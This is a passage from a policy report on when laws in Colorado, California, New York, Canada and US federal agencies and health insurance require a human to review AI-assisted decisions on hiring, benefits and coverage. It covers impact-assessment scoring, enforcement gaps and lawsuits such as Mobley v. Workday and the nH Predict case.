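Colorado's Act excludes the use of AI to summarize, organize or present information for human review, as long as the system produces no score, ranking, recommendation or other inference that materially influences the decision. Whether the Act applies can therefore depend on the form of the output. If a recruiter rejects a nurse because a two-line summary of her CV left out her licence, the employer can argue that the tool only summarized, even though it influenced the decision as much as a low score would have.

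The Act also excludes general-purpose chatbots, provided that nobody contracts, markets, configures or intends them for use in consequential decisions and that an acceptable use policy prohibits such use. A recruiter who pastes 50 CVs into a chatbot and asks for the best five arguably breaks the first condition, because she intends to use it for a consequential decision. Under the EU's draft guidance on general-purpose systems, by contrast, the main consideration is what the provider's documents exclude.

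The Chamber wanted a further exclusion for fixed criteria, such as a minimum credit score or number of years' experience, because a tool that applies them exercises no discretion. The October draft already accepted consistently applied hard cut-offs as a ground for rebutting the presumption. But a criterion can be applied consistently and still be a bad one. *Hidden Workers* (2021), by Joseph Fuller and colleagues from Harvard Business School and the consultancy Accenture, surveyed about 2,250 executives in the United States, the United Kingdom and Germany. Nearly half said that their companies filtered out applicants with an employment gap of more than six months. Such a filter rejects someone who spent seven months caring for a parent.

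### The review after a rejection

When a tool materially influences a rejection in Colorado, the employer must send the applicant a plain-language description of the decision and the tool's role within 30 days. The notice must explain how to get more information, correct personal data and request a review. Staney reports that the adopted rules give the employer 15 days to answer a request for more information. If the applicant asks for human review, the employer has 10 days to confirm the request and 45 days to complete the review.

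The explanation matters because an applicant has little reason to request a review if she can't tell what went wrong. An August draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* would have required specific reasons, not just a reference to the employer's "internal standards or policies." If an incomplete application kept someone from reaching the interview stage, the employer would have had to tell the applicant what was missing, but would not have had to accept the missing information unless the applicant requested human review.

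The Act lets applicants have factual errors corrected, but not opinions, predictions or scores. If the software recorded that an accountant left her last job in 2016 when she left in 2026, she can have the date corrected. If it had the right dates and still rated her a poor match, her only remedy under the Act is to ask a person to reconsider the decision.

For this "meaningful human review", the Act requires the employer to designate someone with the authority to approve, modify or override the decision. The reviewer must be trained, must consider relevant and available primary evidence, and must not default to the system's output. For a job application, that evidence would presumably include the CV and any work samples. The reviewer also needs enough information to understand the tool's intended use, its material limitations, the categories of data it takes in and the principal factors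 behind the output.

Under the adopted rules, AI "may not assist" in the review, so a reviewer shouldn't ask an AI assistant to summarize the CV or compare the applicant with the people who were hired. The ban prevents another model with similar tendencies from confirming the first model's mistake, but it also slows each review.

An employer has to offer a review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". The Act doesn't define that phrase, so the attorney general's rules have to. A review that is reasonable for 20 rejected applicants may not be for 20,000, and the employers with the most applicants are likely to be those that rely most on automated screening. Even with this limit, the Chamber found the October draft's review provisions more prescriptive than the Act allows.

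Even a prompt employer may finish the review too late to help the applicant. If it sends the notice on day 30 and the applicant replies the same day, the employer has until day 75 to finish, and by then somebody else has probably started the job. The Act grants reconsideration of the decision but doesn't require the employer to keep the vacancy open.

### Who enforces the Colorado rules

Rejected applicants can't sue under the Act, because only the state attorney general can enforce it. Until 2030, the attorney general must give an employer 60 days to correct a violation if correction seems possible, unless the employer acted knowingly or repeatedly. The Act covers hiring, lending, housing and several other fields, but it gives the attorney general's department only $46,190 for the 2026–27 budget year, assuming the department will need another 0.4 of a full-time position.

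Enforcement is also on hold. Mills (2026) reports in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* that the AI company xAI sued in April 2026 over the predecessor law, a 2024 act that never took effect. Staney reports that the court order in that case suspends enforcement until two weeks after the judge rules. As of 3 December, the adopted rules were not yet final.

The Chamber still wanted more certainty. With the October draft, the attorney general's office had said it would focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while organizations adjusted. Crenshaw pointed out that this statement wasn't binding and gave no examples. The Chamber asked for either staged dates or at least twelve months between the publication of the final rules and the start of the duties. It also asked for a quantitative analysis of the costs.

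By contrast, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2026), a US privacy group, and two consumer and child advocacy groups urged the state in July to use its rules to close loopholes in the Act. In October the same groups called the draft a positive step but warned that some provisions would let deployers evade responsibility, and EPIC's lawyer Kara Williams repeated the warning at the public hearing. The rebuttal seems open to this kind of evasion. An employer could give recruiters a form that says "I independently reviewed this application" and have them tick it 200 times a day. The requirement that reviewers have enough time offers some protection, because 200 reviews in eight hours leave less than two and a half minutes for each.

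### One ranking in three cities

Suppose an employer receives 87 applications for a job and uses AI software to rank them. A recruiter interviews the top ten candidates, rejects the other 77 without reading their applications, and hires one of the ten. The candidate in eleventh place scored half a point less than the one in tenth. The Colorado draft uses the same numbers to illustrate its notices. The legal outcome depends on whether the job is in Denver, Los Angeles or New York.

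| Job in | The 77 people rejected unread | The nine people interviewed and rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Denver | The Act applies, and the employer has nothing to rebut the presumption with. It owes each person an explanation, and a human review on request where commercially reasonable. | The Act presumptively applies because the recruiter saw the ranking. Good interview notes may rebut this, and the employer then owes no review under the Act. |
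| Los Angeles | The regulations apply if the employer is large enough, because no person was involved. The employer must offer an opt-out or a human appeal, unless an exception for hiring applies. | The regulations don't apply if the recruiter understood the ranking, analysed the other relevant information and had authority to decide. |
| New York | The law applies because the employer relied on the ranking alone. It requires an audit and advance notice, but no review. | The employer still needs the audit and notice, because it used the ranking to screen applicants. It owes no review. |

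The law firm Seyfarth describes California's regulations as requiring opt-out rights where automation replaces human employment decisions. But Zweifel-Keegan notes that employers don't have to provide an opt-out or appeal if they use the technology solely to assess a person's ability to perform the job, and if it works for that purpose without unlawful discrimination. An employer whose ranking measures only job skills could therefore reject all 77 people without reading their applications or offering any of them a human review. The exception seems harder to claim if the ranking also predicts how long someone will stay or what salary they will accept.

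The 77 people whose applications nobody read have a way to reach a human reviewer in Denver and perhaps in Los Angeles, but New York City's law doesn't give them one. The eleventh candidate was the most likely of them to deserve an interview, but none of the three laws requires a closer look at people just below the cutoff.

Reading the files first might take the Denver employer little extra time. At four minutes each, the 77 applications take just over five hours. If ten rejected people request a review and each review takes half an hour, the reviews take five hours, plus the time to send notices. If only two people request a review, waiting for complaints takes less time. So the employer's choice will likely depend on how many people it expects to complain, which is a poor guide to how many it wrongly rejected.

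### What happened in New York

New York's Local Law 144 shows how hard it is to check compliance with a rule that depends on the AI's influence. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers for the documents the law requires. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates.

The other 95% didn't necessarily break the law. Three employers could have no audit on their websites for different reasons. One might not use AI in hiring. Another might use a ranking but give it the same weight as the interview and the work sample, so the law doesn't apply. The third might reject people on the ranking alone and ignore the law. An applicant or a researcher couldn't tell the three apart from their websites. Each employer decides for itself whether its tool "substantially assists" its decisions, and it doesn't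 have to publish or explain its conclusion. Wright and colleagues call the result "null compliance" because a missing audit proves neither compliance nor a violation.

An inspector can ask for internal records, but the city's inspectors found little non-compliance. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of how the city's consumer and worker protection department had enforced the law. The department had received only two complaints about these tools in about two years. It examined 32 companies and identified one case of non-compliance. The state's auditors found at least 17 potential cases at the same companies.

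Those 17 cases were potential violations, so the true number may be lower. Still, the gap suggests that the department's count was low more because of its methods than because of the employers' behaviour. Relying on complaints was likely to fail, since an applicant who gets a standard rejection email doesn't know how much a score counted.

Colorado's presumption addresses part of this problem. An employer that decides its ranking played only a small part needs evidence for that view if the attorney general asks, but it doesn't have to produce the evidence otherwise. If it wrongly treats its tool as outside the Act, it will send no explanations, and the people it rejects won't learn that they had a right to a review.

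### Who may reject an applicant

Employers could settle much of this in advance with a written policy stating who may reject an applicant and what that person has to read first. Staney doubts that many have one. He has worked in the industry for 20 years and can't remember anyone asking a recruiter to show how they had decided on a candidate, although employers tracked how fast recruiters worked. This is one practitioner's experience, but it fits what the ICO found among British employers.

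*Hidden Workers* reports that more than 90% of surveyed employers used recruitment software to initially filter or rank candidates, and 88% agreed that the process screened out qualified candidates for highly skilled jobs because they didn't match the exact criteria. That survey is five years old and covers simple filters as well as AI. Staney cites a more recent JobAssist survey of nearly 5,000 workers in various occupations. Among those who used several AI systems, 59% said that delegating to and managing them had become a meaningful part of their job, but only 24% said their job description or performance goals included this. If recruiters are similar, many review AI output even though nobody has defined that task.

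In Colorado, software developers will have to supply part of the missing policy, because the Act requires them to give employers a tool's known limitations and, where applicable, instructions for meaningful human review. Those instructions are useful only if they are specific enough for a recruiter to act on. For a ranking tool, the developer might explain that scores are unreliable for people with foreign qualifications and tell recruiters to open those files whatever their rank, rather than just telling them to "use human judgment."

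To hold up under Colorado's presumption, a policy could simply name the people who may reject applicants, list the documents they must open, set a maximum number of files per day and require a reason in the recruiter's own words. The employer would also have to accept slower recruitment. Staney says that companies bought these tools to help recruiters get through candidates faster, and that Colorado now treats that speed as evidence.

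### Mobley v. Workday

A lawsuit in California has raised the question of how much AI influences hiring decisions under older law. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used software from Workday, a large supplier of personnel systems. He says all of them turned him down. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. In 2023 he sued Workday itself, alleging that its screening tools discriminated by race, age and disability.

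Workday argued that its customers make the hiring decisions. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin allowed the main discrimination claims to proceed on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent. Mobley alleged that the software took part in the decisions by recommending some candidates and rejecting others, rather than just mechanically applying the employers' criteria. The judge dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination and rejected the argument that Workday was an employment agency.

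In May 2025 the judge gave preliminary certification to a collective action under federal age discrimination law. This allowed other applicants aged 40 or over to join if Workday's tools had scored, ranked or screened them since September 2020 and they had not been recommended for the job.

Under these rulings, a software supplier can face discrimination claims over its part in a hiring decision, and applicants to many employers can pursue an age discrimination claim together at this preliminary stage. The courts did not decide whether Workday's tools discriminated or how much they influenced any one rejection. To judge that influence, a court would need the same kind of evidence that Colorado now expects employers to keep: what the recruiter saw, what else she read and whether she ever went against the recommendation.

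Colorado's Act also splits responsibility between employers and developers in discrimination cases under state law. A developer can be liable only if the employer used the tool as the developer intended, documented or marketed it, and if the output materially influenced the decision. The court then divides fault according to each side's part in the violation, and the Act voids some contract terms that would shift the cost to the other side. An employer that proves its recruiter read the file and decided independently may also clear the developer, and would then be the only party answerable for the rejection.

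## How governments score their own systems to decide who reviews

Colorado's presumption matters only after a tool has affected an applicant. Some governments decide on human review earlier, by having each department assess a system before using it. In Canada, a federal department fills in a questionnaire, and the score determines whether the system may decide alone or a human must make the final decision. US federal agencies classify each use of AI as high-impact or not, without calculating a score, and only high-impact uses need a set of safeguards. In both countries, the organization that wants to use the system does the assessment.

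### Which Canadian systems need a score

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making took effect in April 2019 and covers systems that departments developed or bought after April 2020. It is an internal government policy, not an Act of Parliament, but federal departments must follow it. It applies to administrative decisions, those that affect someone's legal rights, privileges or interests, such as whether to grant a permit, pay a benefit or let a person into the country.

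Canada's directive applies even when the AI has very little influence on the decision. Under the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, a department must assess a system that only summarizes a client's information for the officer who decides. Colorado's Act exempts many tools of that kind. A Canadian department must do the assessment even if an officer makes every decision, and it must also assess a pilot that affects real clients.

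The guide excludes clerical tasks and checks of simple legal criteria, such as whether an applicant is at least 18. The directive covers about 97 institutions, but the Canada Revenue Agency is exempt because of the law that established it. National security systems are also exempt, although the guide encourages departments to follow as many of the directive's requirements as they can.

### From 106 answers to a level

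The questionnaire, called the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, has 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (last updated in May 2026). The answers to the risk questions add up to a raw impact score of at most 169 points. The last column below shows an invented system that recommends whether to end a disability benefit.

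| Risk area | Questions | Maximum points | Invented benefits system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 | 12 |
| System | 9 | 17 | 9 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 | 9 |
| Decision | 1 | 8 | 6 |
| Impact | 20 | 52 | 32 |
| Data | 16 | 55 | 30 |
| Raw impact score | 65 | 169 | 98 |

The mitigation questions are worth up to 77 points. Ten of these are for consulting people about the project, and 67 are for measures such as checking data quality, keeping audit trails, protecting privacy and giving clients a way to challenge decisions. If a department earns at least 80% of the mitigation points, the tool takes 15% off the raw score. Otherwise the score doesn't change. The final score, as a percentage of the maximum, determines which of four levels the system is assigned.

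Appendix C of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* lists what each level requires. The table gives the main differences between levels in the 2023 text.

| Level | Score | Typical effects of a decision | Must a human make the final decision? | Peer review | Approval to operate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | Reversible and brief | No | None | None |
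| II | 26–50% | Likely reversible and short-term | No | At least one expert | None |
| III | 51–75% | Difficult to reverse and ongoing | Yes | At least one expert | Head of the department |
| IV | 76–100% | Irreversible and perpetual | Yes | At least two experts | Treasury Board, a committee of ministers |

At Levels III and IV, the process must also include specific points where a human intervenes before the final decision. *Law at the Speed of AI*, a November 2026 paper on the law governing AI agents, describes the rule in the same terms.

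### How good mitigation can remove the human decision

The invented benefits system has 98 of 169 points, or 58%, which is Level III, so a human must make the final decision about each benefit. If the department earns 62 of the 77 mitigation points, or 80.5%, the tool takes 15% off the 98 points, leaving 83.3, or 49%. The system then drops to Level II and may end benefits without a human decision. With 61 mitigation points, or 79.2%, it would stay at Level III.

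Departments have to complete the assessment twice, once at the start of the design phase and again before the system goes live, and the secretariat's page says that a new assessment with updated information can change the impact level. A project could therefore come out at Level III during design, add consultations and privacy safeguards, claim points for them in the second assessment and go live at Level II. The same passage says that carrying out mitigation measures "does not alter the impact level assigned to a project", but that sentence is about the measures in Appendix C, which a department adopts because of the level it has already received.

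The deduction removes the mandatory human decision only if the raw score is between about 51% and 59%. Systems with raw scores between about 76% and 88% drop from Level IV to Level III, where a human still makes the final decision but the department's head can approve the system.

Some credit for mitigation is reasonable, because better data leads to fewer errors and a good appeal process helps people correct those that remain. But the deduction is the same whichever measures earned the points, and privacy safeguards don't make it easier to restore a benefit that the system wrongly ended. The directive sets only a minimum, so a careful department could still keep an officer in charge of these decisions.

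### What the score measures

The directive defines the four levels mainly by how decisions affect people and whether those effects can be reversed, but the formula gives these factors less weight than the definitions suggest. Questions about impact are worth 52 points, fewer than the 55 for questions about data. A system with the worst possible answers on both the decision and its impact would have 60 points, or 36%, which alone would put it at Level II. It would need about 26 more points for its data, algorithm and other features before a human had to make the final decision. A system that can do so much harm will probably pick up many of those points, for example because it uses sensitive personal data. Still, a simple system with grave effects is less likely to need a human decision than a complicated one with the same effects.

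A department can also get a lower score because it doesn't know the answer to a question. The secretariat tells departments in that position to choose the option with the lowest score. This is cautious for mitigation questions, because the department gets no credit, but it can understate the risk on risk questions. The data questions are worth about 3.4 points each on average. If the true answers to five of them would have earned the maximum, a department that doesn't know them scores about 17 points lower, and the invented benefits system falls from 58% to 48% without any mitigation.

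Some harms are hard to fit into the form. In *Is This Not Enough?* (2026), Das, Ahmed and colleagues compared the published assessment of Canada's visa triage system with applicants' discussions on Reddit. They describe the questionnaire as mostly predefined prompts, often answered with yes or no or on a scale. Applicants wrote about long waits and uncertainty, and the researchers concluded that the assessment didn't adequately capture either. People who post on Reddit may have had worse experiences than other applicants, so the study doesn't show how common these problems are.

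The level also applies to a whole system, not to individual cases. A Level II system may therefore decide even the rare case in which a mistake would ruin someone, and an officer has to decide every case in a Level III system, even when the answer is obvious.

### What departments have published

Departments must publish their assessments, but few did so in the directive's early years. In *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision-Making 3rd Review*, a staff report for the review that led to the 2023 amendments, Bitar, Hall and Deshaies counted five. They attributed the low number to the directive's start date and the COVID-19 pandemic, and thought some institutions might not have known about the directive.

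Canada had 22 Algorithmic Impact Assessments by August 2024, according to Kaye's World Privacy Forum article *How Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment Process and Algorithm Has Evolved* (2024). Nearly half concerned the immigration department's systems. Kaye doesn't break the total down by impact level, so the total doesn't show how often a score required a human decision.

In one example, the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* give a machine learning model for the employment insurance workload a raw score of 30 points and a mitigation score of 29. The mitigation score was too low to qualify for the deduction, so the final score was also 30, which is Level I. The department therefore didn't need peer review, advance notice to clients or direct human involvement in decisions, but it did have to publish a general explanation of the system's role.

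Other assessments cover very different work. Transport Canada assessed a program that estimates, before loading, whether air shipments bound for Canada might contain explosives. The Department of Veterans Affairs assessed automation that supports decisions on disability benefits. The federal police assessed a tool that helps classify images and videos of child sexual exploitation. The questionnaire scores the air cargo and disability benefits programs on the same scale, even though a missed bomb and a wrongly refused benefit are hard to compare.

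Publishing information about these systems has helped people outside government understand them. Kaye interviewed Will Tao, an immigration lawyer who has criticized the assessment process. The immigration department had published an additional analysis of a tool for its international youth work program. Tao and other lawyers learned from this analysis that travel history, medical requests and country of origin affected how the tool categorized applicants. A lawyer can use such information to work out what a client's application should address.

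### What the periodic reviews changed

The directive originally called for a review every six months. The first review, in 2020–21, clarified requirements and strengthened those on transparency and quality. The second produced guidelines on interpretation.

The third review made larger changes, which took effect on 25 April 2023. The Government of Canada's *Amendments to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2023) extended the directive to internal services, including government hiring and the security screening of employees. Departments have to publish the assessment and the peer review's findings before launching a system. The amendments also added questions to the assessment about the reasons for automation and the effects on people with disabilities, and changed the interval between reviews to two years.

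Bitar and colleagues had also warned that automation bias could interfere with human decisions at Levels III and IV. The 2023 text requires a human to make the final decision, but doesn't require that person to check the system's output. In the fourth review, the secretariat proposed in the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) that humans at these levels review the output "for accuracy and appropriateness" and have the power to override it. At Levels I and II, the system could still decide alone, but people would take part in quality assurance and could override decisions.

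The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) proposed requiring departments to document overrides and complaints and use them to find problems. It also proposed that the responsible assistant deputy minister, a senior official, approve each assessment and send the secretariat a summary of how the system meets the directive. The secretariat would publish an annual overview of these summaries.

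The government appears to have adopted at least part of this package. According to the assessment tool's current page, departments must approve their assessments. The page also refers to a second reporting duty that wasn't in the 2023 directive. The proposals didn't change the line between Levels II and III, so the 15% deduction would matter just as much.

### "High-impact" AI in the United States

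US federal agencies follow memorandum M-25-21 from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees agencies on behalf of the president. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), as the memorandum is titled, defines AI as high-impact when its output serves as "a principal basis" for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect. The effect must be on one of six groups of interests, including civil rights, access to housing or credit, access to government services, and health and safety.

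The memo lists 15 categories of use that agencies must presume to be high-impact if the AI's output is a principal basis for a decision. They include diagnosing patients, identifying criminal suspects, assessing the risk posed by foreign nationals who want to enter the country, deciding who qualifies for federal benefits, and hiring or dismissing federal employees. An official who thinks a use in one of these categories isn't high-impact has to explain why in writing to the agency's Chief AI Officer. The Chief AI Officer can overrule that conclusion at any time, and OMB can ask to see it.

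The memo doesn't define "principal basis" or give a threshold. It says that a use can be high-impact whether or not a human oversees the decision, so an agency can't avoid the rule just by having someone confirm the AI's output. It also says that an agency may use AI in one of the listed fields without making it a principal basis for any decision. Suppose a model scores applications for a federal housing loan, and an official reads the score together with the applicant's tax returns and employment record. A Canadian department would have to fill in the questionnaire. A US agency could conclude that the score is only one of several inputs, and then none of the safeguards would be mandatory, even though the official might still follow a wrong score.

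### What a high-impact label requires

For high-impact AI, an agency must follow seven minimum practices: test the system before deployment, complete an impact assessment, monitor the system, train its operators, provide human oversight, offer remedies or appeals, and collect feedback from users and the public. The agency must stop any use that doesn't meet these requirements. Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to comply.

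The practice on oversight is much less specific than Canada's rule. Agencies must ensure human oversight, intervention and accountability "suitable for high-impact use cases", with a fail-safe where practicable, but a human doesn't have to make the final decision. The memo gives a good reason for some flexibility, which is that an automatic safety mechanism may have to act before anyone can approve it in order to prevent harm. That reason doesn't apply to a benefits decision, which can usually wait until someone has read the file. People affected by AI-enabled decisions should have access to a timely human review and a chance to appeal "when appropriate", so a person may look at many of these cases only after the harm has occurred.

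Only an agency's Chief AI Officer may waive one or more of the practices for a particular system. The officer must find in writing that following the practice would increase overall risks to safety or rights, or would unacceptably impede critical operations. The agency doesn't need OMB's approval beforehand, but it must report each waiver to OMB within 30 days, publish a summary and certify every year that the waiver is still valid.

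The US memo exempts pilots from its practices if they are limited in scale and duration and the agency's Chief AI Officer certifies them. Agencies running these pilots should still let people opt out where possible and apply the practices where practicable. In Canada, a pilot that affects real clients needs the same assessment as any other system. The US memo creates no rights for the public, so someone harmed when an agency ignores it can't rely on the memo alone in court.

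### What the 2026 inventories show

Agencies must publish a yearly list of their AI uses. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) set 28 January 2026 as the date for publishing the latest lists and told agencies to update them for the April deadline. For each high-impact use in full deployment, an agency answers nine questions about risk management, including testing, training, fail-safes and appeals. None covers whether a person reviews the output before it takes effect or how often reviewers change it.

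After the deadline, reporters contacted 28 agencies for FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*. The table shows their findings for the agencies they described in detail.

| Agency | High-impact uses | Position after the deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | 90 deployed | Answered all nine questions for each; retired four other uses or returned them to pre-deployment |
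| Labor | 1 | Reported full compliance |
| NASA | 1 | Had not finished its monitoring protocols or independent review |
| State | 2 | Gave no information about appeals for either; retired a third use |
| Environmental Protection Agency | 1 deployed | Had not met all requirements; reclassified a records management system as not high-impact |
| Energy | 2 deployed before April | Reclassified both as not high-impact |
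| National Science Foundation, Nuclear Regulatory Commission, Small Business Administration | None identified | Had nothing to bring into compliance |
| Homeland Security, Justice, Health and Human Services, Transportation, Commerce | Not updated | Had posted no updated inventory and did not respond |

Without the two uses that Energy reclassified, the total is 95 uses, 90 of them at Veterans Affairs. This total leaves out the departments that had posted no update, including Homeland Security and Justice, where an AI error can contribute to someone's detention. Homeland Security agents were using an app called Mobile Fortify to photograph people and check their faces against a database. The department had been operating under a partial government shutdown for more than 50 days, but Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, told FedScoop that this was no excuse for the missing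 update, because agencies had known about the deadline.

The three reclassifications may have been correct. Energy's two uses were versions of Microsoft's Copilot assistant at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, and an assistant that drafts emails isn't a principal basis for decisions about anyone's rights. The answer would be different if employees there also used it to compare job applicants. A reader can't tell from the label alone which use the agency had in mind.

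Few agencies were using waivers, according to FedScoop. It described one at the Department of Energy that covered the independent review of a document search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory. The inventory classed the tool as not high-impact, so the department had waived a requirement that didn't apply. The small number of waivers doesn't prove that agencies followed the practices everywhere else, because an agency no longer needs a waiver for a system once it reclassifies it as not high-impact.

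### Who checks the form, and what a low score saves

| | Canada | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Who assesses the system | The department, under the assistant deputy minister responsible for the program | The agency that uses the AI |
| Who checks the assessment | Expert peer reviewers, from Level II upward | An independent reviewer inside the agency, for high-impact uses |
| Who grants exceptions | A review board for the whole government | The agency's own Chief AI Officer |
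| What a lower result saves | From Level III to II: the human final decision and the department head's approval | All seven minimum practices |

In both countries, the strongest check applies only after an organization rates its own system as risky. The Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* applies to projects at Level II or above. If a department mistakenly scores a Level II system as Level I, no peer reviewer has to look at it. The secretariat oversees compliance and offers advice, but Kaye reports that departments don't have to work with its team. The US reviewer examines the impact assessment, which an agency doesn't need to write if it decides a use isn't high-impact.

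The secretariat could close much of this gap by rescoring some Level I systems itself. There were only 22 published assessments in 2024, so it could have checked all of them.

A low score can save a department a lot of work. In the invented benefits system, the mandatory human decision would occupy about seven full-time staff at the workload calculated earlier, 10,000 cases a month at six minutes each. The department would need those staff if the system scored 58%, but could assign them to other work if it scored 49%. The penalty for scoring too low has been less certain. The directive allows sanctions, but Bitar and colleagues reported that the secretariat had taken no disciplinary action under it by the third review.

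None of this shows that officials deliberately score low. An honest official who is unsure about an answer may pick the more convenient one, and the instruction on unknown answers recommends doing so for the risk questions. *Bureaucratic Silences* (2026), a study of Canada's federal AI register, notes that the effectiveness of impact assessments depends on institutional incentives. Most of those incentives favour Level II for a program manager with a backlog.

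## Rules that require a human for refusals but not approvals

A Canadian impact level or a US high-impact label applies to a whole system, whatever its output in a particular case. Under other rules, software may approve a request by itself, but a person must make or confirm an adverse decision, such as a refusal. US health insurance has some of the most detailed rules of this kind. Insurers often require prior authorization, meaning a doctor must get the insurer's approval before treating the patient.

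### Medicare Advantage

Medicare is the US federal health insurance program for people who are 65 or older or have disabilities. Members can get their benefits through a Medicare Advantage plan, which a private insurer runs and the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) supervises. CMS's *Frequently Asked Questions related to Coverage Criteria and Utilization Management Requirements* (2024) allows these plans to use algorithms in coverage decisions, as long as each decision is based on the individual patient's medical history, the doctor's recommendations and the clinical notes.

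Before a plan refuses all or part of a service as medically unnecessary, a physician or other appropriate health professional must review the decision. The reviewer needs expertise in a field that suits the service and knowledge of Medicare's coverage criteria. CMS doesn't require this review for approvals, so software can approve a request that meets the criteria. A mistaken approval is hard to undo, because a plan that has approved a service in advance can't later refuse to pay for it as unnecessary unless it has good cause or reliable evidence of fraud.

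CMS gives the example of an algorithm that predicts how long a patient will need care after leaving the hospital. A plan can't stop covering the care because of that prediction alone. Someone has to assess the patient's condition before the plan sends notice that coverage will end. If the patient appeals, the plan has to prove that ending coverage was correct.

For 2024, CMS planned to audit plans covering about 88% of Medicare Advantage members and have physicians examine requests that the plans had denied. Its final rule of April 2025 omitted proposals on discrimination by AI and on more detailed reporting of prior authorization, according to Patil and Graham in *The Trump Administration's First Regulatory Action on Medicare Advantage*.

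### The nH Predict lawsuit

CMS's example closely resembles a case filed three months earlier. UnitedHealth, the largest seller of Medicare Advantage plans, uses a tool called nH Predict to estimate how much care a patient needs after a hospital stay and to set a target discharge date. The families of two deceased members sued the company in November 2023. One of the members, Gene Lokken, had broken his leg and ankle in a fall at 91.

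The plaintiffs allege that nH Predict has a 90% error rate, that UnitedHealth knew this, and that it still set targets to keep employees close to the predictions, according to the Wisconsin Law Journal (2025). InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge* recounts that the health news site STAT had reported a goal of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the predicted days. For a 20-day stay, that margin would be less than five hours. According to the Star Tribune's *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances*, the complaint also alleges that the company disciplined and dismissed employees who didn't follow the model, and that patients paid up to $70,000 out of pocket to continue their care. UnitedHealth has said that the tool is only a guide.

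The 90% figure in the complaint comes from refusals that patients appealed and got reversed. People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so the figure doesn't show how often the predictions were wrong for patients who didn't.

No court has decided whether these allegations are true. In February 2025 a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed several claims but let two continue, for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith, according to Becker's Payer Issues' *Judge allows lawsuit over UnitedHealth Medicare Advantage AI denials to move forward*. In March 2026 the court ordered UnitedHealth to disclose internal records on whether it had designed the tool to override doctors' judgment (Law360's *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The et al v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc*). The court had not ruled on whether other patients could join as a class. The U.S. District Court for the District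 of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) set the plaintiffs' deadline for expert evidence at 14 September, and a magistrate judge later moved it to 14 October.

The surviving claims concern a promise of human review. According to *AI in insurance coverage decisions* (Chipman and Graham, 2026), the plan materials said clinicians would make coverage decisions, and the court allowed the disclosure because the plaintiffs say the company broke that promise. An insurer that advertises human review therefore takes on a liability if its clinicians merely follow the software.

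### California and the states that followed

Legislators acted without waiting for the courts. The California Medical Association, which represents doctors, sponsored SB 1120, a bill on AI in coverage decisions. Its *CMA bill to ensure health plan use of AI doesn't interfere* (2024) cites news reports and allegations of insurers using algorithms to deny necessary care. Reports about how quickly doctors at another insurer, Cigna, signed refusals had added to the concern. SB 1120 became law in 2024 and took effect in January 2025.

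Under SB 1120, AI may not deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed physician or another health professional must make that decision, and must be competent to evaluate the specific clinical issues in the case. An earlier version of the bill required a physician to supervise AI-based decisions that approved care as well as those that denied it, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

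The final law still leaves some doubt about approvals. Law360's *A Look At Calif.'s New AI Law For Health Insurers* reads it as allowing only a health professional to determine medical necessity. Taken literally, that could include deciding that care is necessary. But the explicit ban covers only denials, delays and modifications, so an insurer has a good argument that its software may approve requests on its own.

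Several states passed related laws in 2025, including Texas, Arizona, Maryland and Nebraska. Texas bars automated systems from making an adverse determination "wholly or partly", although insurers can still use them for administrative support and fraud detection. Since July 2026, Arizona has required the insurer's medical director to review each denial based on medical necessity, using independent medical judgment and not relying solely on anyone else's recommendation. Neither Texas nor Arizona requires a similar review of approvals.

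The Texas wording restricts software more than Arizona's does. If a doctor reads an AI recommendation to refuse, checks the file and agrees, the software has arguably made part of the decision. Arizona's rule would allow this if the medical director formed a separate view.

### Medicare's WISeR model

Texas and Arizona are also among the six states where CMS began testing AI in traditional Medicare in January 2026. Traditional Medicare had rarely required prior authorization, but the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model introduced it for 13 services, including epidural injections for back pain and electrical nerve stimulators. Private technology companies review the requests. Jones Day's *Coming January 2026 CMS Launches AI Program to Screen Prior Authorization Requests* (2025) noted a possible tension with state laws that limit AI in such decisions. However, those laws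 are aimed at private insurers, and WISeR is a federal program.

According to CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions*, an appropriately licensed human clinician with relevant expertise must review every "non-affirmation", the agency's word for a refusal. For approvals, the aim is "auto-approvals" wherever possible. The table follows the process in CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026).

| Result | Must a clinician review it? | What the doctor or clinic can do next |
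|---|---|---|
| Approval | No | Provide the service; the approval lasts 120 days |
| Refusal because the request doesn't meet Medicare's criteria | Yes | Resubmit without limit, ask to speak to a clinician with specialty expertise, or provide the service and appeal when Medicare denies the claim |
| Dismissal, for example because of an invalid patient number | No | Send a new request with correct details |
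| Denial of a claim because nobody sent the medical records within 45 days | No | Appeal the denied claim |

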